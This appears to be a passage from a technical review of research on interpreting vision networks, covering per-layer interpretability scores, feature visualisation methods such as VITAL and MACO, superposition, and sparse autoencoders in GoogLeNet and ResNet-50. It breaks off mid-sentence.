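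For example, suppose $q^+$ has an average similarity of 0.50 to the strongly activating photographs and 0.30 to the weakly activating ones, and $q^-$ has 0.28 and 0.38. Then $\Delta(q^+)$ is 0.20, $\Delta(q^-)$ is −0.10, and $p = \sigma(0.30/0.16)$, or about 0.87.

### How well the score matches people

The score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy across the units from the 2023 experiment. Since only about 30 people judged each unit, chance variation in their answers would limit even an ideal score to a correlation of about 0.82.

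Zimmermann and colleagues then tested predictions for units that nobody had judged. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring of these units from each network, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. For GoogLeNet, the predicted accuracy averaged 0.99 for the high-scoring units and 0.63 for the low-scoring ones. The accuracy of 236 new participants was close to the predictions, and it was highest on the high-scoring units, lower on random ones and lowest on the low-scoring ones.

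No published check compares the score with people's answers layer by layer. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) proposed an earlier automated method, an interpretability index that averages the similarity between the five photographs that activate a unit most. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares an image classifier's responses to two pictures. To validate it, they had a program choose whichever query was more similar to one of the strongly activating photographs. In ResNet-50, the program's choices matched people's well only in the earlier layers, so the researchers restricted most of their later analysis to an early layer. A similarity measure that recognises shared colours but misses shared subjects would make deep units look less interpretable than they are.

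DreamSim matches people's scores for individual units much better than LPIPS does. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced DreamSim with LPIPS in their score, the correlation for individual units fell from 0.80 to about 0.50, although the averages for whole networks still matched people's almost perfectly. Good agreement on averages can therefore hide large errors on units, and it might hide errors that vary with depth. But DreamSim's correlation is so close to the ceiling of 0.82 that it leaves little room for a large failure in the deep layers.

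Like the human participants, the program can choose correctly by elimination, as rearranging the difference inside the formula shows:

$$\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-) = \left[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^-,E^+)\right] + \left[s(q^-,E^-) - s(q^+,E^-)\right]$$

The second bracket compares the queries only with the weakly activating photographs, so it can raise a unit's score even if the strongly activating ones have nothing in common. Klindt and colleagues' index avoids this problem because it does not use weakly activating images.

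### Results by depth, type and width

Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, leaving out the first and last layer of each. They estimate that an experiment of this size with people would cost over a billion dollars. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest at 0.908. This supports the suspicion that GoogLeNet is unusually easy to interpret, at least from photographs.

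The average score starts high, falls over the first fifth of the network, rises steadily and drops again in the last tenth. For convolutional and linear layers, the rank correlation between depth and score is 0.85 when the layers are sorted into 30 groups by depth and each group is averaged, but only 0.43 for individual layers. The Pearson correlation is 0.38, so a straight-line trend with depth explains only about 14% of the variation between layers. Depth is therefore a poor predictor of any particular layer's score, even though the average curve is smooth.

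The drop at the end may correspond closely to 5b. Each inception module contains six convolutions, counting the 1 × 1 filters that prepare the input for the larger ones. GoogLeNet has 57 convolutions, so the last tenth is roughly the six in 5b. However, the published curve is an average over all the networks, so it does not show whether GoogLeNet follows the same pattern. One of the few scores for a single GoogLeNet layer is 0.912, for the 3 × 3 branch of 4b, which is barely above the average for the whole network.

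The curve uses dataset examples, so it cannot show whether synthetic images get clearer with depth. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the score to feature visualisations in an appendix, where network averages correlated at 0.95 with people's answers, but they did not break these results down by layer. Doing so would be the most direct automated test of the effect of depth, but it would take far more computation. Each visualisation requires hundreds of forward and backward passes through the network, while a single forward pass over the dataset finds the strongly activating photographs for all units.

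Layers also differ in type and width. Linear layers scored slightly higher than convolutional ones, followed by two kinds of normalisation layer, which rescale activations. The researchers plotted scores against depth separately for each type, so a changing mix of types cannot explain the curve. Width is harder to rule out, because wider layers tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.26 for individual convolutional and linear layers, and many convolutional networks, such as GoogLeNet, get wider with depth. The researchers suggest that a wider layer has less need to combine several features in one unit, but they caution that depth may be confounded with width.

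A high score may mean only that a unit responds to something simple, such as the colour blue, which could explain why the earliest layers score highly. A ResNet-50 scored above chance even before training, when its units appeared to depend heavily on colour. Its average score rose to about 0.93 during the first pass through the training data, mainly because of the later layers, and then declined as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, which people find easy to understand, and then replaces them with more complicated ones.

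### Where the two curves differ

| Part of the network | Network Dissection | Machine interpretability score |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Few concepts, mostly colours and textures | High, then falling |
| Middle layers | More objects and parts | Rising steadily |
| End | Most object classes in the last convolutional layer | Falling in the last tenth |

All the methods score units as increasingly interpretable through most of the middle of a network. Their results differ for the early layers because a similarity model can group photographs by a shared colour or edge without a label for it, whereas Network Dissection relies on its few labels for such features.

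The disagreement about the final layers is partly only apparent, because the last convolutional layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 are followed by fully connected layers. On a depth scale from 0 to 1 that excludes each network's first and last layers, AlexNet's conv5 is at 0.6 and VGG-16's last convolutional layer is at about 0.85. The most detailed results from Network Dissection therefore stop before the depth at which the machine score falls, and cannot show what happens in a layer like 5b.

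GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 do have convolutional layers in that region, and Zhou and colleagues report more objects in the higher layers there too. Both findings could be right, because a unit can match a concept whose examples look very different. A channel for "chair" might respond to armchairs, stools and office chairs, which share a label but not much colour or shape. Visualising the channel would be similarly difficult, since a single image would have to show all these forms or only some of them.

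### Scores from 2025 and 2026

More recent results for the last layers also conflict, even when the definitions of interpretability are similar. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) tests whether a channel has one meaning, and compares channels in layer3 and layer4, the usual names for the last two stages of a ResNet. The layer4 channels were much more polysemantic, with a median score higher than those of three quarters of the layer3 channels. This agrees with what Olah and colleagues saw near the top of GoogLeNet.

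*CoE* (2025) also measures polysemanticity but finds a different pattern. Its score reflects how a unit's response is divided among separate meanings, such as blue and yellow. The average score peaked in the third stage and was lower in the shallowest and deepest layers. In a ResNet, the third stage would be layer3, so the two results are opposite. The most likely reason is that the methods define separate meanings differently. One method might count armchairs and stools as two meanings, and the other might count them as one.

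*From Colors to Classes* (2025) uses named concepts, as Network Dissection does, and applies them to vision transformers. Early layers mostly encoded colours and textures, while later ones encoded objects and a greater number of concepts. In a transformer, even the first layer can combine information from the whole image, so growing receptive fields cannot be the only reason objects appear late.

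*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examines DINO, a vision model trained without labels, using a dataset of bird photographs. One score measures whether a unit has a single meaning, and the other uses a language model to explain units and simulate their responses. Both scores peaked before the final layer. For the model's own units, more of the scores were undefined towards the earlier layers, so the decline at the end is better supported than any ranking of the early layers.

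## Whether a better visualisation method makes deep layers readable

To find out whether the method or the layer makes an optimised image of a deep unit hard to read, researchers can visualise the same unit with different methods. Scores computed from photographs can't answer this question because they describe only the unit. If a new method produces a readable image, the problem was the old method rather than the layer. If the image stays unreadable with every method they try, the unit may have no meaning that a person could name, although a better method might still be found.

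A method can make a picture readable by adding things the unit does not respond to. In the extreme case, a program could ignore the network and output a photograph of a dog. A clearer picture is therefore evidence against the old method only if the picture's subject comes from the network.

### One image for many appearances

CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output has to respond to red, yellow and green peppers, whole or cut open, and the objective does not specify which kind to draw. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune suggested that different areas of the image may develop towards different kinds of pepper, which would explain the mixed colours and scattered fragments. This resembles Øygard's idea that optimisation has to fill in the details a unit ignores, but here the details conflict across the image rather than between layers. Starting from a different random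 image seldom helps, because optimisation usually produces the same picture.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore chose the starting images more carefully. For a class output, their program does the following:

1. It runs the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network and records the 4,096 activations of each in fc7, the last hidden layer.
2. It reduces each set of 4,096 numbers to 50 and then to a point on a two-dimensional map, where similar photographs lie close together.
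3. It divides the points into ten clusters.
4. For each cluster, it averages the 15 photographs nearest the centre, pixel by pixel.
5. It starts the usual optimisation from each average image instead of from noise.

The ten images for "bell pepper" include a single red pepper on a white background, several yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. The images for "grocery store" include rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park. The researchers also tried starting with a blurry object in the middle of the image and then updating the centre more than the edges, which left far fewer duplicated fragments.

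For hidden units, they clustered the 1,000 photographs or patches that activated each unit most. They found units with several facets in every layer, and more facets in higher layers. If that is right, a single image leaves out or mixes more facets in higher layers, and visualisations near the top of a network are harder to read partly because each unit is shown with only one image.

The results are weaker evidence than they look, because an average of 15 photographs already contains rough colours and a rough layout. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues judged that the approach had limited success. A clear facet can also mislead. CaffeNet's top labels for two of the "grocery store" images were "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second. A person who saw only one of these images would probably say the unit detects fruit.

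### The diversity term

Olah and colleagues dispensed with the chosen starting points and relied on the diversity term instead. Its formula starts from a Gram matrix for each image $r$, whose entries record how strongly channels $u$ and $v$ of layer $n$ respond at the same positions:

$$G^{(r)}_{uv} = \sum_{i,j} h_n[i,j,u]\,h_n[i,j,v]$$

The diversity term is the negative cosine similarity between these matrices, summed over all pairs of images:

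$$C = -\sum_r \sum_{s \neq r} \frac{\text{vec}(G^{(r)}) \cdot \text{vec}(G^{(s)})}{\lVert \text{vec}(G^{(r)}) \rVert \, \lVert \text{vec}(G^{(s)}) \rVert}$$

Here "vec" turns a matrix into one long list of numbers. For example, a layer might have two channels, each with an activation of 2 at one position and zero elsewhere. If both are active at the same position, all four entries of the matrix are 4. If they are active at different positions, the diagonal entries are 4 and the others are 0. The cosine similarity between the two matrices is $32/(8 \times \sqrt{32})$, or about 0.71, so the program treats the images as somewhat different even though they contain the same amount of each feature.

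The matrix sums over positions, so it stays the same when both features move together to another part of the grid. The diversity term therefore separates images by which features occur together, regardless of where they occur. This suits textures, but it does not push the optimiser to assemble scattered fragments into a whole object.

The clearest success in a deep layer is the ball detector in 5a, since only the diverse images show the range of balls it responds to. The unit was the same throughout, so the original method was at least part of the reason that range had not been visible. Olah and colleagues point out that the way the images divide up the range can still be unnatural. A viewer might want footballs in one image and golf or tennis balls in another, but the diversity term only requires the images to differ. In 5b, diverse images were not enough, and Olah and colleagues usually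 needed photographs as well to identify a subject.

### Invariance in early layers

If invariance alone ruined visualisations, early layers should show little of it. Cadena, Weis and colleagues, in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018), tested how much the images that activate an early unit can differ. They optimised a set of images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for a single neuron, with this objective:

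$$L = \sum_i y(x_i) + \alpha \sum_i \log P(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i \neq j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

The first term is the neuron's activation, and the second favours images that a separate model scores as natural. The third is the distance between the two most similar images in the set, which the program measures by comparing activations in the preceding layer. Maximising the average distance would work less well, because the program could then put half the images at one extreme and half at the other. For each neuron, the researchers used the largest $\lambda$ that kept the average activation above 90% of its maximum.

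In conv3_1, the fifth convolutional layer of VGG-19, the smallest distance grew at least twofold and in some cases up to a hundredfold. A network with random weights showed nothing similar, so the invariance comes from training. Some units responded to a texture, such as a dark grid, wherever its lines fell. Others responded to a shape at a particular place, even when its colour and size changed. In comparable layers of ResNet-50, very few units responded to textures in this way.

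Early units can therefore be highly invariant in layers where people have little trouble with the pictures. The difference may lie in what happens when an optimiser mixes the variations. Cadena and colleagues averaged pairs of images for the shape detectors and found that the averages looked fairly similar to the originals and still activated the units strongly. The average of a car's front and rear views is not a car. (Averaging did spoil the patterns of the texture detectors, so mixing is not always harmless in early layers either.)

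The study also supports the suspicion that the channel objective distorts images. One unit responded to a circular pattern with rays in one part of its receptive field. When the researchers optimised a larger image for all positions at once, they got oriented edges without the circular pattern. If this also happens in 5b, optimising single neurons might recover some shapes that the published collages lack.

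### Limiting what the optimiser can draw

Even with a separate image for each facet, an optimiser that is free to change any pixel can still produce noise and fragments. A generator network $G$, which draws an image from a short code $z$, restricts it much more severely. The program looks for the code that maximises $a(G(z))$, and by the chain rule the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial z} = \left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

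The program still computes how each pixel should change, but the first factor discards any change that the generator cannot produce. If the generator has learned to produce only images that look like photographs, high-frequency noise mostly disappears.

Nguyen and colleagues introduced a deep generator network for feature visualisation in 2016. Their later version produced faces for a channel in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Earlier researchers had already seen readable images in that layer without a generator, so the faces are little evidence of whether a generator would make a layer like 5b readable.

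MACO, the method of Fel and colleagues, imposes a much simpler constraint. Each wave in the Fourier form of an image has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its peaks). MACO fixes the magnitudes at values typical of photographs and optimises only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\, a\!\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\right)$$

Here $r$ contains the fixed magnitudes and $\varphi$ the phases. The optimiser can no longer add more high-frequency noise than a typical photograph contains, but it can still move edges freely because their positions depend on the phases. MACO also records which parts of the image mattered during the optimisation and can make the rest transparent.

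*Sparks of Explainability* describes the aim as keeping the images in the space of natural images. Fixed magnitudes do not guarantee this. Combined with random phases, they produce something like a picture of clouds, and they do not determine how many eyes a dog in the image has. In an experiment with people that used only class outputs, Fel and colleagues found the vision transformer harder to interpret than both ResNet-50 and VGG-16, by more than six standard errors in each case.

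### Matching the activations of photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximising the unit's activation with a search for an image whose activations throughout the network resemble those of real photographs. A picture covered in dog faces might activate a "dog" output very strongly, but the program penalises it because it would also produce far more strong face activations than a photograph of one dog.

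For a class output, the reference images are 50 random photographs of the class. For an inner unit, they are the 50 crops, each from a different photograph, that activate it most. The program compares each channel in several layers as follows:

1. It sorts the channel's activations in each reference image from smallest to largest.
2. It averages the sorted lists, which gives a typical smallest value, a typical second-smallest value and so on.
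3. It ranks the activations in the new image in the same way.
4. It sets a target for every position, so that the position with the highest activation gets the highest typical value, and so on down the list.
5. It changes the image to reduce the mean squared difference between activations and targets.

Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 1 and 3 at three positions in the new image, and the typical sorted values are 0, 2 and 7. Matching the values by rank gives targets of 7, 0 and 2, so the mean squared difference is $(4+1+1)/3 = 2$. Like the diversity term, this comparison ignores where a feature occurs within a channel, although channels in deep layers may respond only when parts are in the right arrangement.

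Inner units need an extra step, because their reference crops also contain things the units ignore. For example, a unit that detects animal ears may have grass in most of its crops. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score before matching. They compute the scores with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the unit and divides its response among the earlier activations that contributed to it. Activations caused by the grass then get little weight, even when they are strong.

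### Results in the last layers

The researchers compared VITAL with MACO, optimisation in Fourier space, and DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses activation statistics but can only visualise classes. The table shows the share of class images to which the network itself and CLIP, choosing among the class names, gave the intended label. The last row is for photographs that the network had classified correctly.

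| Images | ResNet-50: own label | ResNet-50: CLIP label | ViT-L-16: own label | ViT-L-16: CLIP label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 25.3% | 1.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 99.8% | 68.2% |
| Photographs | – | 69.1% | – | 64.8% |

The CLIP scores are more useful because CLIP was not used to make the images. They show that a visualisation of a class output, even in a large vision transformer, can be about as recognisable to another network as a photograph. A unit deep in a network can therefore have a readable visualisation, at least if the unit has a known label.

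The low scores for MACO and the Fourier method probably exaggerate the difference. Both methods maximised class logits, so it is odd that the network rarely labelled their images correctly. Görgün and colleagues blame irrelevant features that mislead the network. Their settings suggest another reason, which is that the network was given an enlarged crop about a quarter of the size of the image at each step, but was tested on the whole image. The scores are clearly a poor guide to how readable an image is, because ResNet-50 labelled only 2.1% of MACO's higher-resolution images correctly, even though the researchers found them easier to read than the lower-resolution ones.

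A test on 90 inner units of ResNet-50 raises the same doubt. It measured how often a synthetic image activated a unit more strongly than one of the 50 photographs that activated it most. This happened 56% of the time with VITAL, 31% with the Fourier method and 26% with MACO. In Borowski and colleagues' experiments on GoogLeNet, synthetic images activated channels about ten times as strongly as photographs did. The networks differ, but a gap this large suggests that the two older methods were not working at their best on ResNet-50.

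The most relevant pictures come from ResNet-50's last hidden layer, which is as close to the class logits as 5b is in GoogLeNet. Görgün and colleagues visualised the three channels that contributed most to each of three classes. They identified stripes and fur texture for "zebra", legs, ears and particular coat colours for a dog breed, and groups of fruit for "pineapple". MACO's images of the same channels were harder to interpret, particularly for the animals. Since only the method differed, this suggests that a better method can make some channels just below the class outputs readable. But the researchers chose the classes because they were interesting, and the channels because they mattered to those classes, so images of a random channel might be much harder to interpret.

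Other channels of ResNet-50 had several meanings. MACO's image for one of them activated the network for both burritos and dogs' bodies, and another involved submarines, lotion and bulbuls (songbirds). Görgün and colleagues clustered the strongest crops for such channels and made a separate image for each cluster, much as multifaceted visualisation does. These images are clearer, but the channel still has several meanings.

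### What people made of the images

The VITAL study gave 58 volunteers three tasks. In the first, they rated how well each image matched a class name, from 1 to 5. In the second, they rated how well each synthetic image matched photographs that strongly activated an inner unit of ResNet-50. In the third, they saw one class image with no other information and described it in a word or short phrase. A language model then measured how close the description was to the class name.

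The class name biases ratings in the first task. Someone who has just read "tiger" may see stripes in a vague orange pattern and rate it highly, even though nobody would have identified it as a tiger unprompted. In the third task, the researchers split participants into three groups so that nobody saw the same class drawn by two methods, because one picture could have given away the subject of the other.

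VITAL did best on all three tasks. In the first two, it received about ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 as the other methods. In the third, its median similarity to the class name was more than 0.2 higher. Its images at the 5th percentile had a similarity close to 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the others. Participants in the third task had no label, so their answers are good evidence that VITAL makes class outputs easier to recognise.

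The evidence for inner units is weaker because only the second task included them. VITAL makes an image resemble the crops that most activate a unit, and participants rated how closely the image resembled such crops. A method that copied the crops and ignored the unit could therefore score well. It would have been more informative to have participants describe the images for inner units in their own words, but these units have no class names, so the researchers would have needed another standard for a correct answer.

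A follow-up with 42 people used the prediction task with covered photographs. For nine inner units of ResNet-50, participants were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier method. These percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, three from each person. If so, the 95% margin of error for the difference between VITAL and MACO is about 7 points, slightly more than the difference. All three scores are far above the 67% that Zimmermann and colleagues found for synthetic images in GoogLeNet, so the choices in this follow-up were probably easier.

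Görgün and colleagues report that participants had low confidence about some inner units. Among the class images, complex scenes such as an ambulance were difficult, and a Persian cat lost local detail and had an unrealistic structure. One would expect such errors from a method that compares how much of each feature is present but not where it is.

### Where the readable detail comes from

All these methods use information from photographs, but in different amounts. MACO uses the same magnitudes for every unit, so any difference between its pictures of two units must come from the network or from chance. A generator is also the same for every unit, although it may add some of the realistic detail itself. VITAL and multifaceted visualisation use photographs chosen separately for each unit, so the subject of the picture can come from the photographs too.

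Görgün and colleagues added photographs of other classes to the reference sets for ResNet-50's class outputs. With 5, 10 and 20 wrong photographs, the share of the resulting visualisations that CLIP labelled correctly fell from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%. ResNet-50 itself still labelled at least 99.8% of them correctly. The reference photographs affect what an outside observer recognises in a visualisation but barely affect the output it is meant to explain.

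When VITAL matched only an early layer, its images showed colours and textures. Matching only a deeper layer brought in shapes, but with more high-frequency noise. Matching all the layers produced the most realistic images. Much of the natural look of a VITAL image may therefore come from the statistics of photographs in early layers, even when the unit being visualised is in a late one.

The pictures still have some value, because the program uses the photographs only through the network's activations, and the relevance scores depend on the particular unit. A stronger control would keep the same crops for an inner unit but use relevance scores from a different channel. If the picture hardly changed, it would mostly reflect the crops.

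VITAL might well produce clear images of balls or brass instruments for 5a, where Olah and colleagues could name many concepts from dataset examples. In 5b, they found no particularly meaningful ideas even with dataset examples. A program that averages the activations of 50 such photographs could produce a tidy picture even if the photographs had little in common, which would make the channel look more coherent than it is.

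### How the network processes a visualisation

A readable picture can also fail to show what a unit does on real photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023, revised 2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues altered GoogLeNet so that the visualisations of its class outputs showed other classes or unrelated pictures, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In ResNet-50, they gave all 512 units of one layer nearly the same visualisation without any loss of accuracy. They conclude that a regulator could not rely on visualisations to audit a model that someone else had trained.

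Ordinary networks contain no such alterations, so the researchers also tested an unmodified GoogLeNet. They made ten visualisations for each of ten random classes, using the 2017 method, and compared them with photographs of the same class. At each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of activations. They then rescaled the result:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

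Here $s_{\text{vis}}$ is the correlation between a visualisation and a photograph of its class, $s_{\text{same}}$ is the correlation between two photographs of one class, and $s_{\text{diff}}$ is the correlation between photographs of different classes. For example, values of 0.21, 0.30 and 0.20 would give a similarity of 0.1. A similarity of 1 means that the network responds to the visualisation as it would to another photograph of the class, and 0 means that it responds as it would to a photograph of a different class.

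The similarity stayed close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, a visualisation of a cat produced activations no more like those of a cat photograph than a photograph of a pizza would. The similarity rose only in the last third, starting at around 4d if the sub-layers are spread evenly over the nine modules.

Unfamiliar subject matter is not enough to explain the visualisations' low scores. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from NINCO, a collection of objects that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. The network processed two NINCO photographs of the same class much more similarly than it processed a visualisation and a matching ImageNet photograph, except in the last few layers.

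The rise near the top offers limited reassurance. The optimiser maximised a class output, and the layers just below that output have to produce a high score for the class, so some resemblance to real examples there is almost inevitable. Geirhos and colleagues caution that a higher correlation in late layers does not mean that the activations arose in the same way. They also treat the check as necessary but not sufficient. A realistic image of a cow on grass could pass the check even if the unit it visualises responds only to grass.

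They also prove that knowing which images activate a neural network's unit most and least, and the two activation values, is not enough to determine how the unit responds to other images. For any unit whose activation varies, another possible unit has the same two extremes but behaves so differently that no rule for reading the visualisations can be reliable for both. This worst-case result is compatible with people's success on the prediction task, because real units may be more predictable than the worst case. Among 84 units of GoogLeNet, people did better on those for which the direction of steepest ascent changed less during the first steps of optimisation (a rank correlation of −0.36). A broader measure of the straightness of the optimiser's path showed no relationship, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

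A clear picture of a top-layer unit therefore shows something that can activate the unit, but not necessarily what activates it in photographs. Similarly, if synthetic images and photographs activate a 5b channel by different routes through the network, an unreadable collage is weak evidence that the channel responds to a jumble in ordinary use. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore rather than confirm, always alongside photographs, and running their check on every new method. VITAL would have an advantage on that check because it already matches the activations of photographs in several layers, so a high score would be less impressive from VITAL than from a method that only maximised the unit.

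## Whether single channels are the wrong thing to visualise in deep layers

VITAL and the other methods change how images are generated, but for inner layers they still mostly visualise one channel at a time. A complementary test is to keep the layer fixed and change the target. If another kind of target in 5b gave readable images where single channels give collages, the problem would be the choice of unit rather than the depth of the layer.

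The alternative target is a direction in activation space. At each position of its grid, 5b produces 1,024 activations, one per channel, which together form an activation vector. A direction is a set of weights $v_z$, one for each channel, usually scaled so that their squares sum to one. Its objective is a weighted combination of channels:

$$a_v(x) = \sum_{i,j}\sum_z v_z\,h_n[i,j,z]$$

A single channel is the direction with a weight of one on that channel and zero on all others, so the optimiser can visualise single channels and other directions in the same way.

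Each class logit is also a direction in 5b, up to constants, so the layer has at least 1,000 directions with known class labels, regardless of what its individual channels respond to.

GoogLeNet's structure gives a reason to doubt 5b's single channels in particular. The output of every lower module goes through a max-pooling step that handles each channel separately, so it matters which features share a channel. But the averaging and the linear layer above 5b could work equally well with any mixture of its channels. In 5b, the division into channels matters only because the module replaces negative totals with zero.

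### One channel, several meanings

The 4e channel that responds to cats, foxes and cars shows how a single channel can be a poor target for visualisation. Cats and foxes look alike, so one detector for furry faces could cover both, but that would not explain the response to cars.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has channels by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is anything the network represents about the image, such as the presence of a car. The overlap causes little interference as long as most features are absent from most images.

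Suppose two channels, A and B, have to represent three features. Cats get the direction (1, 0), foxes (0, 1) and cars (0.6, 0.8).

| Image contains | Channel A | Channel B | Car direction, 0.6A + 0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Fox | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Car | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Cat and fox | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

Channel A responds to cats and cars, channel B responds to foxes and cars, and neither responds only to cars. A later layer can still detect cars by computing 0.6A + 0.8B and ignoring totals of 0.8 or less. This fails when a cat and a fox appear together, but few photographs contain both.

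An optimiser can produce images that would be unlikely as photographs. When it maximises the car direction, an image of a cat beside a fox can score 1.4, while a car of the same strength scores only 1.0. Superposition can therefore spoil the optimised image even when researchers have found the right direction, though the photographs that activate this direction most would still mainly show cars.

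*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a likely case of superposition. GoogLeNet has a clear car detector in layer 4c, but in 4d it spreads the car feature over several channels that mainly detect dogs. Layer 4c already separates cars from dogs, so the mixing in 4d can't be due to an inability to tell them apart.

### Random directions and whole activation vectors

If the channels were an arbitrary choice, a random direction should be just as easy to interpret. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* by finding the held-out photographs that most activated single units and random combinations of units. In both cases, the photographs shared recognisable properties. Bau and colleagues later got a different result with Network Dissection. When they randomly rotated the activation space of AlexNet's conv5, which preserves all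 its information, the new axes matched far fewer concepts than the original channels.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues called their experience broadly consistent with both results. Random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than channels did. The measured result probably deserves more weight, because the 2013 comparison relied on the researchers' visual judgement, and people can find something in common among almost any small set of photographs.

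Channels can be better than random directions but still not the best directions available. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that AlexNet's channels and other single neurons are a worse basis for explanations than the principal components of its activations, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. Klindt and colleagues also found directions that were more interpretable than single neurons.

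Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) took their directions from real photographs in *Activation Atlases*. They ran a million images through GoogLeNet and recorded one activation vector from each, at a random position. They arranged the vectors on a two-dimensional map with similar ones close together, divided the map into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell and optimised an image for each average. Their objective also rewarded a small angle between the image's activation vector and the target, so that the optimiser could not succeed simply by making everything stronger. (In the example above this would hardly help, because the vector for a cat and a fox together points almost exactly along the car direction.)

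The resulting pictures were clear enough to make predictions from. The researchers noticed noodles in the pictures that favoured "wok" over "frying pan", and pasting noodles onto a photograph of a frying pan made the network label it a wok. But an average activation vector describes everything in a typical patch of a photograph, perhaps a dog's ear and the grass behind it, so a clear picture of the patch doesn't show whether the network represents the ear and the grass separately.

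### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for the separate features. The training goes as follows:

1. A program runs photographs through the finished network and records activation vectors $h$ from one layer.
2. An encoder turns each vector into feature activations, $f_i = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot (h - b))$. There are usually several times as many features as channels.
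3. A decoder rebuilds the vector as $\hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$.
4. The program adjusts $w_i$, $d_i$ and $b$ to reduce a loss, and repeats this for many vectors. The network's own weights stay fixed.

*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) gives the standard loss, which for non-negative feature activations is

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

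The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector, and the second is a penalty that favours explanations with little total activation. In the two-channel example, the autoencoder can rebuild the vector (0.6, 0.8) as one unit of "car", with a penalty of $\lambda$, or as 0.6 of "cat" and 0.8 of "fox", with a penalty of $1.4\lambda$. The penalty therefore favours learning a car feature. For the rare photograph of a cat and a fox, though, it favours the wrong explanation, because "cat" plus "fox" has a penalty of $2\lambda$, while 1.25 of "car" plus 0.25 of "cat" gives the same vector with a penalty of $1.5\lambda$.

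A common variant, the TopK autoencoder, keeps the $k$ largest feature activations for each vector and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty. Researchers can therefore choose directly how many features can be active at once.

### Sparse features in GoogLeNet

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on GoogLeNet's early layers, up to 3b. Channel 359 of 3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder divided it mainly into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton trained two more autoencoders with larger values of $\lambda$, the third feature became weaker and the other two stronger. Another 3b channel, which responds most to boundaries with fur on one side, separated into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one.

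Gorton checked photographs at ten levels of activation, not just the strongest, and found that these features kept their meaning over much of their range. Gorton presents them as examples that seem representative and does not try to prove the trend systematically. The results also come from layers where single channels already give fairly readable images.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, used sparse autoencoders to study the higher layers 4a to 4e. Each autoencoder had 16 times as many features as the layer had channels (8,192 features in 4a and 13,312 in 4e), with 32 active at a time. Some features in 4b and 4c responded to animals facing left or right, and features in 4d and 4e seemed specific to particular species.

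Bozoukov calls the optimised images for these features "very abstract" and hard to interpret, although they were usually consistent with the photographs. Olah and colleagues found some of their best single-channel images in the same modules. Both judged the images by eye, probably by different standards, but optimising for a cleaner feature clearly does not guarantee an image that is easier to interpret.

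For 5b, Bozoukov cites a 2024 blog post by Gorton, titled as a preliminary exploration. According to Bozoukov, Gorton shows that sparse autoencoders can recover interpretable features from polysemantic neurons in 5b, and traces a circuit of connected features from 5a to 5b. This weakens the conclusion Olah and colleagues drew from the collages, that 5b no longer represents particularly meaningful ideas, because the layer may represent such ideas in directions that its channels mix together. Examples can show that some readable features exist in 5b, but not how common they are.

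Gorton also reports an early experiment in which a small fraction of 5b's features were very concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch, while most were more spread out over the layer's parallel branches. A feature with weights in several branches must involve several channels, so no image of one channel could isolate it.

### Testing channels and learned directions on people

In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) used the prediction task to compare 80 channels of ResNet-50 with directions derived from them. The channels came from 43 layers, grouped into four stages called layer1 to layer4. They recruited 560 people and analysed 40 answers from each of the 393 who passed the quality checks.

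They found the directions with non-negative matrix factorisation, not with a sparse autoencoder. It approximates a table of activations $A$, with one row for each example and one column for each channel, as

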